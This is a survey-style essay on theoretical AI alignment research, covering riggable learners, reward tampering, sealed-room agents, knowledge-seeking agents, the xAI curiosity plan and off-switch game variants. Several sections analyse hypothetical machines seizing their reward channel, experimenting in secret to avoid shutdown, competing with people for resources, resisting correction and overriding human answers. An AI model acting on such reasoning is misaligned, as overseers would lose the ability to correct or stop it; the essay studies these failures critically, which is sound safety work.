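An uninfluenceable learner might define the right goal as whatever its owner wanted when she switched it on. Ana and Ben will give the same answers whatever the owner wanted, so their answers aren't evidence, and the learner won't give up any value to hear them. If it assigns a 20% probability to her having wanted A and 80% to B, it pursues B, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, rather than A, which has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 = 2. The riggable learner calculates an expected value of 10 for pursuing A, but by the owner's standard the expected value is only 2.

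If the uninfluenceable learner could ask the owner herself, and she answered truthfully, its prospect would rise to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2. It would pay up to 2 to hear from her. It also has no reason to nudge her towards A, since a nudge would only make her answer less informative. (Ease still matters to its choice of action. Without her answer, it would pursue A if it were more than 2/7, or about 29%, confident in it.)

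Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because honest evidence can't shift a probability on average, whichever evidence the machine collects. But a machine can still influence some unriggable processes. Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer. If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the child can't change the odds by choosing whom to ask. But in a world where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the choice of parent determines which career the child becomes certain of. No fact about that world could make both answers right. If the parents always agree, asking either reveals the same fact, and the process is uninfluenceable.

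A chess example shows the harm. A coin toss decides whether a machine plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can press a button that changes its goal to making the other side win. The chance that its goal is a white win is one half whether or not it presses the button, so the process is unriggable. The machine presses the button because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

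Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Over a large enough set of possible worlds, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average goals and so the same best behaviour. To match the child with unpredictable parents, they have to suppose that in a world where both parents say banker, the right goal is one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. This goal is mathematically valid, but neither parent meant it, so the result is less reassuring than it sounds.

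A riggable learner can also choose an action that is worse than an alternative by every goal it might learn. Suppose that asking Ana lowers the score by 1, and that a machine that asks nobody keeps giving goals A and B equal weight. Pursuing A without asking scores 5 under that equal weighting, while asking Ana and then pursuing A scores 9. So the machine gives up a point to ask, even though it already knows her answer. Pursuing A without asking would have scored higher by either goal alone, with 10 instead of 9 by A and 0 instead of −1 by B. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable learner with the best policy never makes such a sacrifice. Every riggable process would lead to one if the goals it is learning about were systematically replaced in some way.

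### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated machines on the career example in a grid of twelve squares. Money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1. The father stands one square from the start, and the mother stands two squares away on the other side. An ordinary learner adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches, and stays evenly split between the two careers if it asks neither. A *counterfactual* learner takes as its goal whatever the mother would say if asked, even if no one asks her. The experimenters treated her answer as correct.

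| What the machine expects the parents to say | What the ordinary learner does | Score it expects | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, all equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
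| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The row in which both parents would say "doctor" is the most relevant to correction. The machine can predict their answer, and the father is only one step away. But it avoids both parents because, with a divided goal, it can still count half the value of the money.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with the example of an envelope. If people tell a machine to pursue the goal they will write down and put in the envelope in an hour, the machine can write the message itself. If they instead tell it to pursue the goal they *would have* written had they never switched it on, a forged message is useless, because it is not evidence of what they would have written.

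Learning from what people would have written in a world without the machine removes its reason to tamper, but it also restricts what a correction can do, because that imagined message doesn't include anything people learned from watching the machine work. When they tell it to stop, the order matters only as a clue to the message. Once the machine is sure of the message, it has no further reason to defer, a problem known as fully updated deference. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. So designers who keep the power to rewrite the goal give the machine a reason to influence how they use that power. If they give up the power, they must define the right goal correctly in advance, including details such as what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

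### When the lesson is a number

In reinforcement learning, people can send the machine a number, its reward, instead of answering questions, and it learns which actions increase that number. This creates a clear opportunity for tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a precedent from 1954, when experimenters raised rats' reward directly through an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre.

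Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argued that a capable machine would find its way to such tampering by trying to learn what its reward means. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen described the setting. He imagines a magic box that displays, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world is compared with how good it could be. The box removes the usual worry that people will measure the wrong thing. The argument then runs as follows:

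1. People point a camera at the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to the machine as reward. Nobody can write down a complete model of the real world, so the machine has to learn what raises its reward.
2. It considers two hypotheses. Reward may follow the number on the box, or it may follow the number that the camera picks up. All its experience fits both, because nothing has ever come between the box and the camera.
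3. The hypotheses disagree about what would happen if someone held a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If the test is cheap compared with what the answer could be worth, the machine runs it.
4. The camera reads the paper and the reward goes to 1. The machine concludes that reward follows the camera.
5. Its best plan is now to keep a "1" in front of the camera for as long as possible. People might take the paper away or unplug the machine, so it has a reason to put that out of their power. More resources always make the arrangement a little safer, which leads it to compete with people for them.

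People can't teach the machine to abandon this conclusion. If they send a 0 whenever they catch it tampering, the 0 reaches it through the same channel, and it learns only that tampering is a bad idea when people can see it. Cohen and colleagues write that the machine may infer that sending the reward was what satisfied people, and that "no observation can refute that".

An example with invented figures shows that even a small chance that reward follows the camera can justify the paper test. The machine has 100 days to run and earns 0.6 a day by honest work, for a total of 60. The test takes a day. If reward follows the box, the machine earns 0.5 that day instead of 0.6, for a total of 59.9. If reward follows the camera, it can earn 1 every day, for a total of 100. If the machine puts the chance that reward follows the camera at 1%, its expected total with the test is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 ×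 59.9 = 60.3, compared with 60 without it. The machine runs the test if it puts that chance above about 1 in 400.

Suppose people would permanently switch the machine off at the end of the day if they caught it with the paper. At 1% suspicion, it would then run the test only if it thought the chance of being caught was below about 0.5%. The threat of correction therefore deters the machine from experimenting openly, but also gives it a reason to look for a way to experiment in secret.

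### Which assumptions carry the argument

Cohen and colleagues rely on six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced machine:

1. It generates hypotheses about an unfamiliar world at least as well as people do.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward follows the camera.
4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
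5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why some achievement is impossible, a machine with a wide enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
6. It can beat weaker opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

Whether a machine is biased against the camera hypothesis depends on what it has observed. If it has only ever observed chess positions, "the world is a chessboard and winning is rewarded" is a far simpler theory than one that includes a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records the score. Such a machine might never form a hypothesis that includes the cell. A machine that does paid work in the real world has to model cameras and computers anyway, so a theory that involves them adds little complexity.

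More basically, critics doubt that a machine would pursue reward just because it understands that tampering would produce it. Training may have given it some other aim. A monk can believe that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it because it would change what he wants. Defenders reply with the example of a machine that must master one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty attempts at each. It can't do well unless it treats the score as evidence of what it should be doing. This is a good reason to expect such a machine to be able to pursue reward, but a weaker reason to expect it to do so in everything, since it could chase the score in a new game for the sake of another aim. Even a machine with another aim, however, has a reason to control its reward, so that nobody can train the aim out of it. This leads to the same interference, for the same reason as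 with Omohundro's chess robot.

Designers can do most about the assumption that a machine gives up little reward by running a test. In the example, a machine that maximized only today's reward would compare 0.6 for honest work with at best an even chance of getting more from the paper. It would run the test only if it put the chance that reward follows the camera above 20%, instead of above 1 in 400. Cohen and colleagues discuss this short-sightedness, or *myopia*, as one remedy. A machine that stopped learning before people put it to work would have no reason to run the test, but it couldn't adapt to anything new.

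They also discuss risk aversion, which violates the assumption about rational learning. A machine that judged each plan by the worst result it considered plausible would value the test at 59.9 and honest work at 60, so it would leave the camera alone. Imitation learning also avoids the problem, because a machine that copies people has no reward to seize. But a risk-averse machine forgoes useful experiments along with dangerous ones, and an imitator does only what a person might have done.

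The remaining assumptions are harder to attack, partly because they depend on the phrase "sufficiently advanced". Anyone who thinks a given machine couldn't outwit its operators can say that it isn't advanced enough for the argument to apply. The argument is therefore little help in predicting when the danger begins.

Replacing a numerical reward with richer human input doesn't obviously help. A machine in an assistance game learns from a person's actions, but it observes them through sensors, so it can be uncertain whether its goal is to give her what she wants or to make the sensors record certain behaviour. Having a person approve every action doesn't help much either, because a machine that planned to seize its reward would already need to choose actions that didn't look suspicious.

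### Leaving the exploration to a mentor

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) addresses the same danger, that a machine could take over the world and set its own reward from then on. The design seals the machine in a room with a human operator and has it maximize only the reward from the current episode, a limited stretch of work. Opening the room ends the episode, so nothing the machine causes outside can increase that reward. In episodes meant for exploration, or trying actions to see what happens, a human mentor chooses the actions and the machine learns from the results.

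A mentor can avoid experiments that any sensible person would see were disastrous. She is also expensive, so it matters how often the machine needs her. A natural rule is to hand an episode to her with a probability proportional to the expected information gain from watching her. If G is that gain in bits, the probability is

p = ηG, or 1 if ηG is larger than 1

where η is a constant that the designers choose. A short calculation limits how often this can happen. The machine begins with a finite amount of uncertainty, H bits, and by its own estimate it can't expect to remove more than that over its whole life. Each episode removes at least pG bits on average. Since p is never more than ηG, p² is never more than ηpG, and adding this up over all episodes gives

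expected total of p² ≤ ηH

Suppose the machine starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, which is 10 bits of uncertainty, and η is 1. The expected total of p² is then at most 10, so the expected number of handovers over n episodes is at most √(10n). That is at most 100 handovers in the first 1,000 episodes (10%) and at most about 3,160 in the first million (about 0.3%).

The rate of asking falls towards zero, but the machine may never stop asking. If the probability of asking, p, were 1 in the first episode, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, the sum of p² would stay below 1.65, but the machine would still ask about 14 times on average in the first million episodes and would keep asking after that.

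These limits hold only if the machine's hypotheses include the truth about the world and about the mentor's habits. If they do, the machine also learns to predict the results of copying her, so it has no reason to accept less reward than copying her would bring, though it won't learn the effects of things she never tries.

The rule alone doesn't prevent the paper test. The mentor would never hold a "1" in front of the camera, but the machine might in one of its own episodes, because it expects to gain from it. The sealed room and the short horizon are meant to remove that expectation, and they have to work physically. Tripwires could end an episode at the first sign of a breach, though they would be a lot of trouble for a developer who wasn't worried about this danger.

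### Asking before a step that cannot be undone

Most learning methods assume that a machine can recover from its mistakes. When it can't, it needs to ask before it acts. How often it needs to ask depends on whether it can use one answer to help with the next case.

A hypothetical machine runs a boiler. Every day it reads the temperature and either opens or shuts a valve, and the wrong choice permanently wrecks the boiler. In the first case, there is no pattern, so at each new temperature either choice is equally likely to be the safe one. If the machine guesses at one new temperature instead of asking, the boiler has a 50% chance of surviving. After five such guesses the chance is about 3%, and after ten it is about 0.1%. A cautious machine therefore has to ask about every temperature it hasn't seen before, however long it has been running.

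Now suppose that shutting the valve is safe below some unknown temperature and opening it is safe above it. The machine can remember the highest reading at which the mentor said "shut" and the lowest at which she said "open", and ask her only when a new reading falls between the two. It never wrecks the boiler, because it acts alone only when her earlier answers show which action is safe.

If the readings arrive at random, the learner rarely needs to ask. On day n, it asks only if the new reading is closer to the unknown temperature than every earlier reading on the same side. The chance of that is at most 1/n for each side, or 2/n in all. Adding up these daily chances gives, on average, at most about 15 questions in the first 1,000 days and about 29 in the first million.

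But the number of questions depends heavily on the order of the readings. If the temperature creeps towards the unknown point from one side, every reading falls in the gap and the machine has to ask every day. It would still never ask more than 101 questions if the readings were whole degrees from 0 to 100, but there is no such limit if they have unlimited precision.

The guarantee also requires that the mentor is always right and answers in time, and that the pattern is as simple as the machine assumes. If opening the valve becomes dangerous again above 95 degrees, a machine that was told to open it at 60 will open it at 96 without asking. This is another case of misspecification, and the first mistake leaves no chance for correction.

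A machine whose goal is to keep the boiler intact, and which trusts the mentor, has its own reason to follow a rule like this and to keep her available. But that reason applies only at temperatures it is unsure about. If she tells it to leave the valve alone at a temperature it already considers settled, its goal of gaining information gives it no reason to obey.

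## Curiosity as a safety plan, 2023 to 2025, and its forerunners

The machines in the models discussed so far learn because knowledge helps them achieve something else, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent has learning as its final goal. Researchers studied such agents from 2011 onwards, partly because the agents have no reason to seize control of their own reward. In 2023 Elon Musk proposed curiosity as a safety plan, arguing that a machine devoted to understanding the universe would preserve humanity because people are interesting.

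### An agent that only wants to know

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, described a learner that needs no teacher to reward it. Its goal is to explore its world completely. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, state the goal as a formula. The agent treats each world it might be in as a computer program, which takes in the agent's actions and returns observations. Each program has a prior weight. The agent's history *h*, its record of actions and observations so far, rules out every program that would have returned something different. If ρ(*h*) is the total weight of the programs that remain, the agent's utility is

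u(*h*) = −ρ(*h*)

The agent tries to rule out as many possibilities as it can. It scores itself only at a fixed distance in the future, so it will accept learning little now if that lets it know more later.

Suppose there are eight equally likely worlds. An experiment that splits them into two groups of four leaves half the weight whatever the result, for a utility of −0.5. An experiment that separates one world from the other seven has a 1 in 8 chance of leaving an eighth of the weight and a 7 in 8 chance of leaving seven eighths, for an average utility of −0.78. The agent therefore prefers the even split. An observation that all eight worlds predict rules out none of them, so it has no value to the agent.

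Ring and Orseau gave the knowledge-seeking agent and three others access to a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its inputs with any others. The agent that maximises reward sets its reward to the highest value. The agent whose goal is defined by what it observes feeds itself the observations that meet the goal. The agent that scores points by predicting its next observation feeds itself something easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent soon has no reason to use the box, because it already knows what the box would show it. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that knowledge "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". He suspected that no other non-trivial goal has this property.

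The 2011 agent could also fool itself by treating noise as information. It assumed that every possible world was deterministic, so it had no hypothesis in which a flickering screen was random. Each flicker ruled out the programs that had predicted a different one, and the agent counted this as learning. Orseau admitted that it might stare at a television showing static forever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes the same weakness in agents that seek out whatever they find hardest to predict.

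Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, fixed this by having the agent maximise expected information gain. Suppose a screen shows eight random dots at a time, each equally likely to be black or white, while asking a person a question would settle which of two equally likely theories is right. The dots have an entropy of 8 bits and the answer 1 bit, so an agent that seeks unpredictable observations watches the screen. The repaired agent expects to learn nothing from the dots and 1 bit from the person, so it asks the question. Orseau and colleagues also showed that the repaired agent learns to predict the results of actions it never takes.

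### Why it would resist a shutdown

An agent that can't fake its goal has one less reason to fight the people in charge of it, because it has no false reward to protect. But it still needs to keep running. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau placed the agent's code in the world, where other things could rewrite it. They concluded that the knowledge-seeking agent must prevent such rewriting, because it needs its intelligence to keep choosing informative actions. The risk of being rewritten also makes it explore more cautiously.

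Ring and Orseau distinguished the knowledge-seeking agent from an agent whose only goal is to survive. A pure survivor would stay in an empty room forever, while the knowledge-seeking agent would try to leave. A reward-maximiser with a delusion box can become a pure survivor, because once it controls its reward it only has to stay intact. Ring and Orseau therefore thought the knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for general AI. They judged an agent by whether it does what it was designed to do, and the design doesn't include people.

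The 2013 agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Orseau's example of a trap is a situation in which the agent's observations would be the same whatever it did. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines an agent's death in nearly the same way, and a permanent shutdown also fits that description.

Martin and colleagues found that whether a reward-maximising agent seeks or avoids death can depend on the range of its rewards. Death counts as zero reward, so an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if all rewards are zero or more, and seeks death if they are all negative. A knowledge-seeking agent is always in the first group, because expected information gain is never negative. For that agent, being off is never better than running, and it is worse as long as there is anything left to find out. Designers could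 penalise the agent for every hour it runs, but this would give it a second goal besides knowledge.

A correction gives this agent information, but most of it arrives when people try to make the correction, so the agent can learn it without letting them succeed. Suppose the agent expects to learn 1,000 bits over the rest of its life, and people unexpectedly try to switch it off. Their attempt teaches it 3 bits about what alarms them, which it keeps whether or not they succeed. If stopping them takes time in which it could have learned 10 bits, it gives up those 10 bits to save the other 990. The agent might even provoke attempts at correction to see what people do, and still never let one succeed.

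As it learns, a machine in an assistance game has less reason to defer, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent has less reason to resist, because an agent with only 10 bits left to discover can lose at most 10 bits. This offers little reassurance, because the world is unlikely to run out of things to discover soon, and the agent has most to lose at the beginning, when its makers are most likely to find mistakes in it.

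Curiosity can also be dangerous when nobody interferes. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examined reward-seeking agents guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any computable world. The guarantee requires them to keep exploring, since an action they have neglected might turn out to be better. Two of the best-known designs explore just as a knowledge-seeking agent would. Cohen and colleagues proved that, unless such an agent can find near-maximal reward that lasts forever, every event either eventually happens or the agent permanently loses the ability to cause it. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or too restricted to destroy itself.

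As with the boiler, the risks add up if the agent keeps exploring. The theorem applies to any event, so the disaster could be the loss of a city. It doesn't apply to an agent whose designers can rule out some kinds of world in advance. Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor, as the sealed-room design does.

### The argument that people are interesting

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who works on "artificial curiosity", had predicted years before Musk that curious machines would take an interest in people. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he said this interest would last as long as the machines did not understand life and civilisation. In the long run he expected them to care much more about other machines and to move into space, where there is a billion times more sunlight. He pointed out that plenty of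 frogs survive although people are much smarter than frogs, but he conceded that people have exterminated many species by accident. In his account, then, curiosity protects people only for a time, and afterwards their safety depends on the machines preferring to live elsewhere.

Musk made a stronger claim in July 2023, when he presented his new company, xAI, in an online talk. Fortune (2023) reported that he planned to make xAI's models "maximally curious" and predicted that such an AI would be "pro-humanity". *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) reports his argument that humanity is probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together, so a superintelligent machine that wanted to understand the universe would rather have people in it.

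He preferred curiosity to moral rules partly because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes him, anyone who programs morality into a machine has to decide whose morality to use. He also worried about inversion, the idea that a machine taught to be good has learned everything it needs to be the opposite.

Musk's argument does support a limited conclusion. Once people are extinct, nobody can study them, so a machine that still has a lot to learn about them loses something by killing them all. But the machine will compare every use of its resources, including other ways of studying people. In an invented example where Musk's premise is true, the machine has 100 units of resources, and research on everything except people yields 15 findings a year per unit. A free human civilisation takes up 60 units and yields 1,200 findings a year, while a small captive population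 takes up 5 and yields 400.

| What the machine does | Findings about people | Other findings | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes people | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Leaves them free | 1,200 | 600 | 1,800 |
| Keeps a few in captivity | 400 | 1,425 | 1,825 |

People are more interesting than anything else here, whether free or captive, and removing them is the worst option. The machine still puts them in captivity, because leaving them free takes 55 more units and it gets slightly more findings by using those units on something else.

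Yudkowsky and Soares raise this objection in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that happy, healthy, free people are not an especially efficient way to turn resources into truths, so a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used fruit flies to argue that curiosity about a species need not protect it. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and this usually goes badly for the flies. A curious machine might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations. It might also get bored. Scientists have built colonies of contented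 rats to see what would happen, then returned to other experiments once they knew. In the invented example, the machine would value a free civilisation less than no people at all if the civilisation became so familiar that it yielded fewer than 900 findings a year.

The best defence of Musk's view is probably that captives don't behave like free people, so a machine studying how a civilisation develops needs one it hasn't disturbed. If the captive population is worth only 300 findings, the total for captivity drops to 1,725 and the machine leaves people free. So Musk could be right about some machines at some times. But people's freedom would then depend on the machine's research, and would last only until the machine had its answer or found a more efficient way to get it.

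Musk's argument is about whether people survive, and nothing in it gives them a say in what the machine does or a way to correct it. Even a machine that protected a free civilisation as its favourite object of study would have a reason to stop that civilisation from switching it off. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Musk first build a machine that follows orders and then order it to be curious. He could then tell it to stop if it started to vivisect people, whereas he couldn't reverse a decision to make it maximally curious from the start.

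### Getting the right kind of curiosity

Alexander also objects that nobody knows how to give a machine this goal. Developers could reward a machine for acting curious and punish it for acting incurious, but many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training. A machine might uncover lost Mayan cities and send probes to Neptune's moons because its goal is to determine the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve that most easily by emptying the solar system. A machine curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children, and one drawn to complexity might replace people with random noise.

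The first and last of these goals have flaws like those Orseau had already identified. The machine that prefers noise is like the 2011 agent in front of the detuned television. The machine that empties the solar system makes the world easy to predict. Orseau told MIRI that if someone mistook knowledge-seeking for the ability to predict all futures, the resulting agent might jump into a trap because its future there would be easy to predict. The 2013 agent has neither flaw, but its designers wrote its goal as an equation. Developers who train a machine by reward can't check that it has learned that equation rather than a similar one.

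Yudkowsky and Soares argue that xAI's chatbot, Grok, has already shown the problem. After xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk complained that it had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate. xAI also had to tell Grok not to look up what Musk or the company had said about controversial subjects. Musk then planned to train new versions of Grok on data without the material he blamed for the trouble. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this to help, because they think training a machine to seek truth doesn't make it care about truth.

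The episode is good evidence that an instruction to be truthful can go badly wrong. It is much weaker evidence about Musk's main claim, because Grok is a chatbot that tries to satisfy its users and no one has shown that it is curious about anything.

Musk's point about moral rules has some force, and Astral Codex Ten agrees that there is reason for unease about building one group's values into a machine. But it finds little evidence that training an AI on moral rules makes it flip to the opposite values. OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard not to praise Hitler, and ChatGPT refuses to. If such flips were a real danger, a curious machine could flip too, and come to prefer dull moon dust to cities. Choosing curiosity also doesn't avoid the question of whose values to use, because Musk would still have chosen the goal.

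Musk may since have moved away from the promise that people will be safe. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (Zvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Musk no longer seems very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. Mowshowitz is a critic, and his reading is unsympathetic. If it is right, Musk would no longer see the possibility that a curious machine might replace people as an objection to the plan.

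### Understanding without an agent

Musk's plan and the knowledge-seeking agent both assume that a machine must want knowledge to acquire it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, reject this assumption and propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing any goal in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data. The other would answer questions with probabilities that account for uncertainty in the theories.

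The proposal matters to this dispute because the system could also help choose experiments, normally a job for something that seeks information. Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilistic predictions are enough for this. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. Test A comes out positive 90% of the time if the first theory is right and 10% if the second is, so its expected information gain is 0.53 bits. For test B, the figures are 60% and 40%, and the gain is 0.03 bits. For an experiment that infects healthy people, they would be 99% and 1%, and the gain would be 0.92 bits.

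If researchers ask the system to rank the three by information gain alone, it puts the infection experiment first. They refuse to do it and run test A instead. The system loses nothing when they refuse, because it was only answering a question. A knowledge-seeking agent with the same probabilities would have a reason to run the infection experiment anyway, and to get around anyone who objected.

The researchers could also ask the Scientist AI how likely each experiment is to harm someone. Bengio and colleagues want to use these estimates as a guardrail for AI agents. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of various harms, and the guardrail blocks the action if the risk is above a limit that people have set.

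A system that doesn't choose its outputs for their effects loses nothing by being shut down, however much it was about to learn. It doesn't need to be uncertain about its goal, because it has none, and it doesn't need to trust the person who can shut it down. But several conditions must hold for it to avoid the pressure to resist.

Its training must not reward it for the effects of its answers. Suppose an election forecaster gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning, and the forecast is sound, so the result has an entropy of 0.97 bits. If publishing a figure of 95% would swing enough voters that the candidate did win 95% of the time, the entropy would fall to 0.29 bits and the forecaster would score better. Training it on the results of its own published forecasts would therefore favour manipulation. The forecaster would be using the electorate to make results more predictable, much as Ring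 and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent uses its delusion box to make its observations more predictable. Bengio and colleagues would fix the training objective independently of the system's interactions with the world. They would also have the system make predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence, which is similar to the counterfactual learner's approach.

People also have to decide which of the ranked experiments to run. If a company connected the system to a robotic laboratory and told it to run whichever experiment ranked highest, the combined system would seek knowledge even though neither part had goals of its own. It might still be fairly safe if it ranked one experiment at a time from a list of approved procedures, because disabling an off switch would not be on the list. It would be much less safe if it ranked year-long research programmes that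 it had devised itself, because a programme yields more information if nobody can interrupt it.

A third worry is that training might accidentally produce an agent. Bengio and colleagues answer that their training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and that more computing power brings the system closer to it. They also argue that a system can model deceptive agents without being one, as a scientist can. Both arguments seem reasonable, but the first describes the limit of training. A real system stops short of that limit, and nobody can yet rule out that its remaining errors serve some purpose. The paper is a research plan and doesn't test this.

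Finally, developers have to accept a system that doesn't act. Bengio and colleagues expect that some won't, so they offer the guardrail. An agent behind a guardrail still has whatever reasons it had before to resist correction, and it gains a reason to learn which of its plans the guardrail would allow.

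## The off-switch argument under weaker assumptions, 2024 to 2026

An agent that acts in the world needs a reason of its own to leave its off switch alone, whether or not it works behind a guardrail. The off-switch theorem shows that a robot has such a reason when it is unsure what a person wants and can ask her. But the theorem assumes that the robot maximises expected utility, trusts how it updates its beliefs and is the only machine in the game, and that the person knows everything that matters and always chooses correctly. Earlier researchers had let the person make mistakes. Between 2024 and 2026, others relaxed the remaining assumptions and found several reasons why a robot that values people's knowledge might still bypass them.

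### Agents that would rather not ask

Good's theorem, that free information is worth having, applies only to agents that rank their choices by expected utility. Neth points out that designers may want a different rule, because many people give extra weight to the worst possible outcome and might want their machines to do the same. One such rule is risk-weighted expected utility. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a reduced probability, such as the probability squared.

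An invented example shows how such an agent can turn down free advice. An action is equally likely to gain 100 or lose 100, and a person who is right 80% of the time can advise on it. A robot that asks her and follows her advice gains 100 in 40% of cases, loses 100 in 10%, and does nothing in the rest. By expected utility that is worth 30, so an ordinary robot asks. The risk-weighted robot calculates

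−100 + 0.9² × 100 + 0.4² × 100 = −3

where 0.9 is the chance of doing no worse than 0 and 0.4 is the chance of gaining 100. Doing nothing is worth 0, so it doesn't ask. Nor can it listen and then stay cautious. Once she had approved, it would value acting at −100 + 0.8² × 200 = 28, and it would act. What it fears now is that a mistaken approval will talk it into a loss.

This robot does nothing, which is harmless here. But if "doing nothing" meant continuing its present plan, and "acting" meant changing the plan as people suggest, the robot would refuse to hear the suggestion, given the same figures.

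Other agents work with a range of probabilities where they lack the evidence for a single figure. If they also dislike ambiguity, they too will sometimes avoid information. Suppose a robot can take a bet that gains 100 if a fair coin has landed heads and loses 50 if it has landed tails. At first, the robot values the bet at 25. Alice has seen the coin, but the robot can only put the chance that she tells the truth somewhere between 10% and 90%. Whichever side she names, the robot's range for the chance of heads becomes 10% to 90%. If it judges the bet by the lowest chance in that range, it values the bet at 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35 and turns it down. Since either answer would make it refuse a good bet, it would rather not ask. The bettor with the racing tip did not have this problem because she had a single estimate of how often the tipster was right.

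Good's theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, and Neth doubts that a capable machine would be. Exact updating is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. A machine is also a physical object, and a clever one will realise that its updating could go wrong. For the robot that was 99% sure an action would gain 100 rather than lose 100, acting was worth 98 and waiting for a perfect answer was worth 99. If there is a probability *d* that the robot will act on the opposite of the answer it gets, asking is worth 99 − 100*d*, so it acts without asking once *d* is above 1%.

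Neth assumes for the sake of argument that decision rules describe AI agents, and concedes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to such a rule. His cases therefore show gaps in a proof but don't predict what any system will do. Designers could also decide not to build agents that are sensitive to risk or ambiguity. He accepts this as reasonable but considers it a real drawback, because such an agent could not share an attitude that many of its users have.

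### When the answer may be wrong

A robot can meet every condition of Good's theorem and still not defer. In Neth's version of the hotel example, Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, she approves the booking in 90% of cases, and those bookings are worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5.

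Now let ε be the probability that her answer misrepresents what she wants, whichever way she would have answered. Her mistaken refusals lose good bookings and her mistaken approvals let bad ones through, at an average loss of 5:

value of asking = 0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This drops below 40 when ε is above about 1.2%, so Alice has to be right almost 99% of the time. In the earlier version of the example, where Rob was much less confident, she only had to be right about 69% of the time.

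At an error rate of 2%, asking is worth about 39.7 and booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob books without asking. He would still be happy to hear her opinion if he could ignore it. If she refused, he would think it 84% likely that she really disliked the hotel. But a bad booking loses only 5 on average and a good one gains 45, so booking anyway would still be worth about 2.8. He would book whatever she said, so hearing her opinion would leave his expected value at exactly 40.

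For any error rate above zero, Rob stops asking once he is confident enough. If he thought the value was between −1 and 99, one wrong answer in about 9,800 would make him stop.

Rob may get a wrong answer because the channel is noisy and he hears "yes" as "no". Engineers can probably fix that. Wrong answers are harder to prevent when people lie about what they want, deceive themselves, or answer strategically. Designers could try to make Rob assume that nobody does these things, but that would badly handicap him at any task that requires an accurate picture of people. Neth's example is Diplomacy, a board game in which players make alliances and betray them.

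One could object that Rob is right to book if he has good reason to think the refusal is a mistake, because booking then serves Alice better. Neth agrees, as long as Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because the robot would defer even if designers had described people's preferences incorrectly, so people could still stop it. If people's answers can mislead the robot, whether it defers depends on its prior over their preferences, and a good prior is presumably as hard to specify as a good goal.

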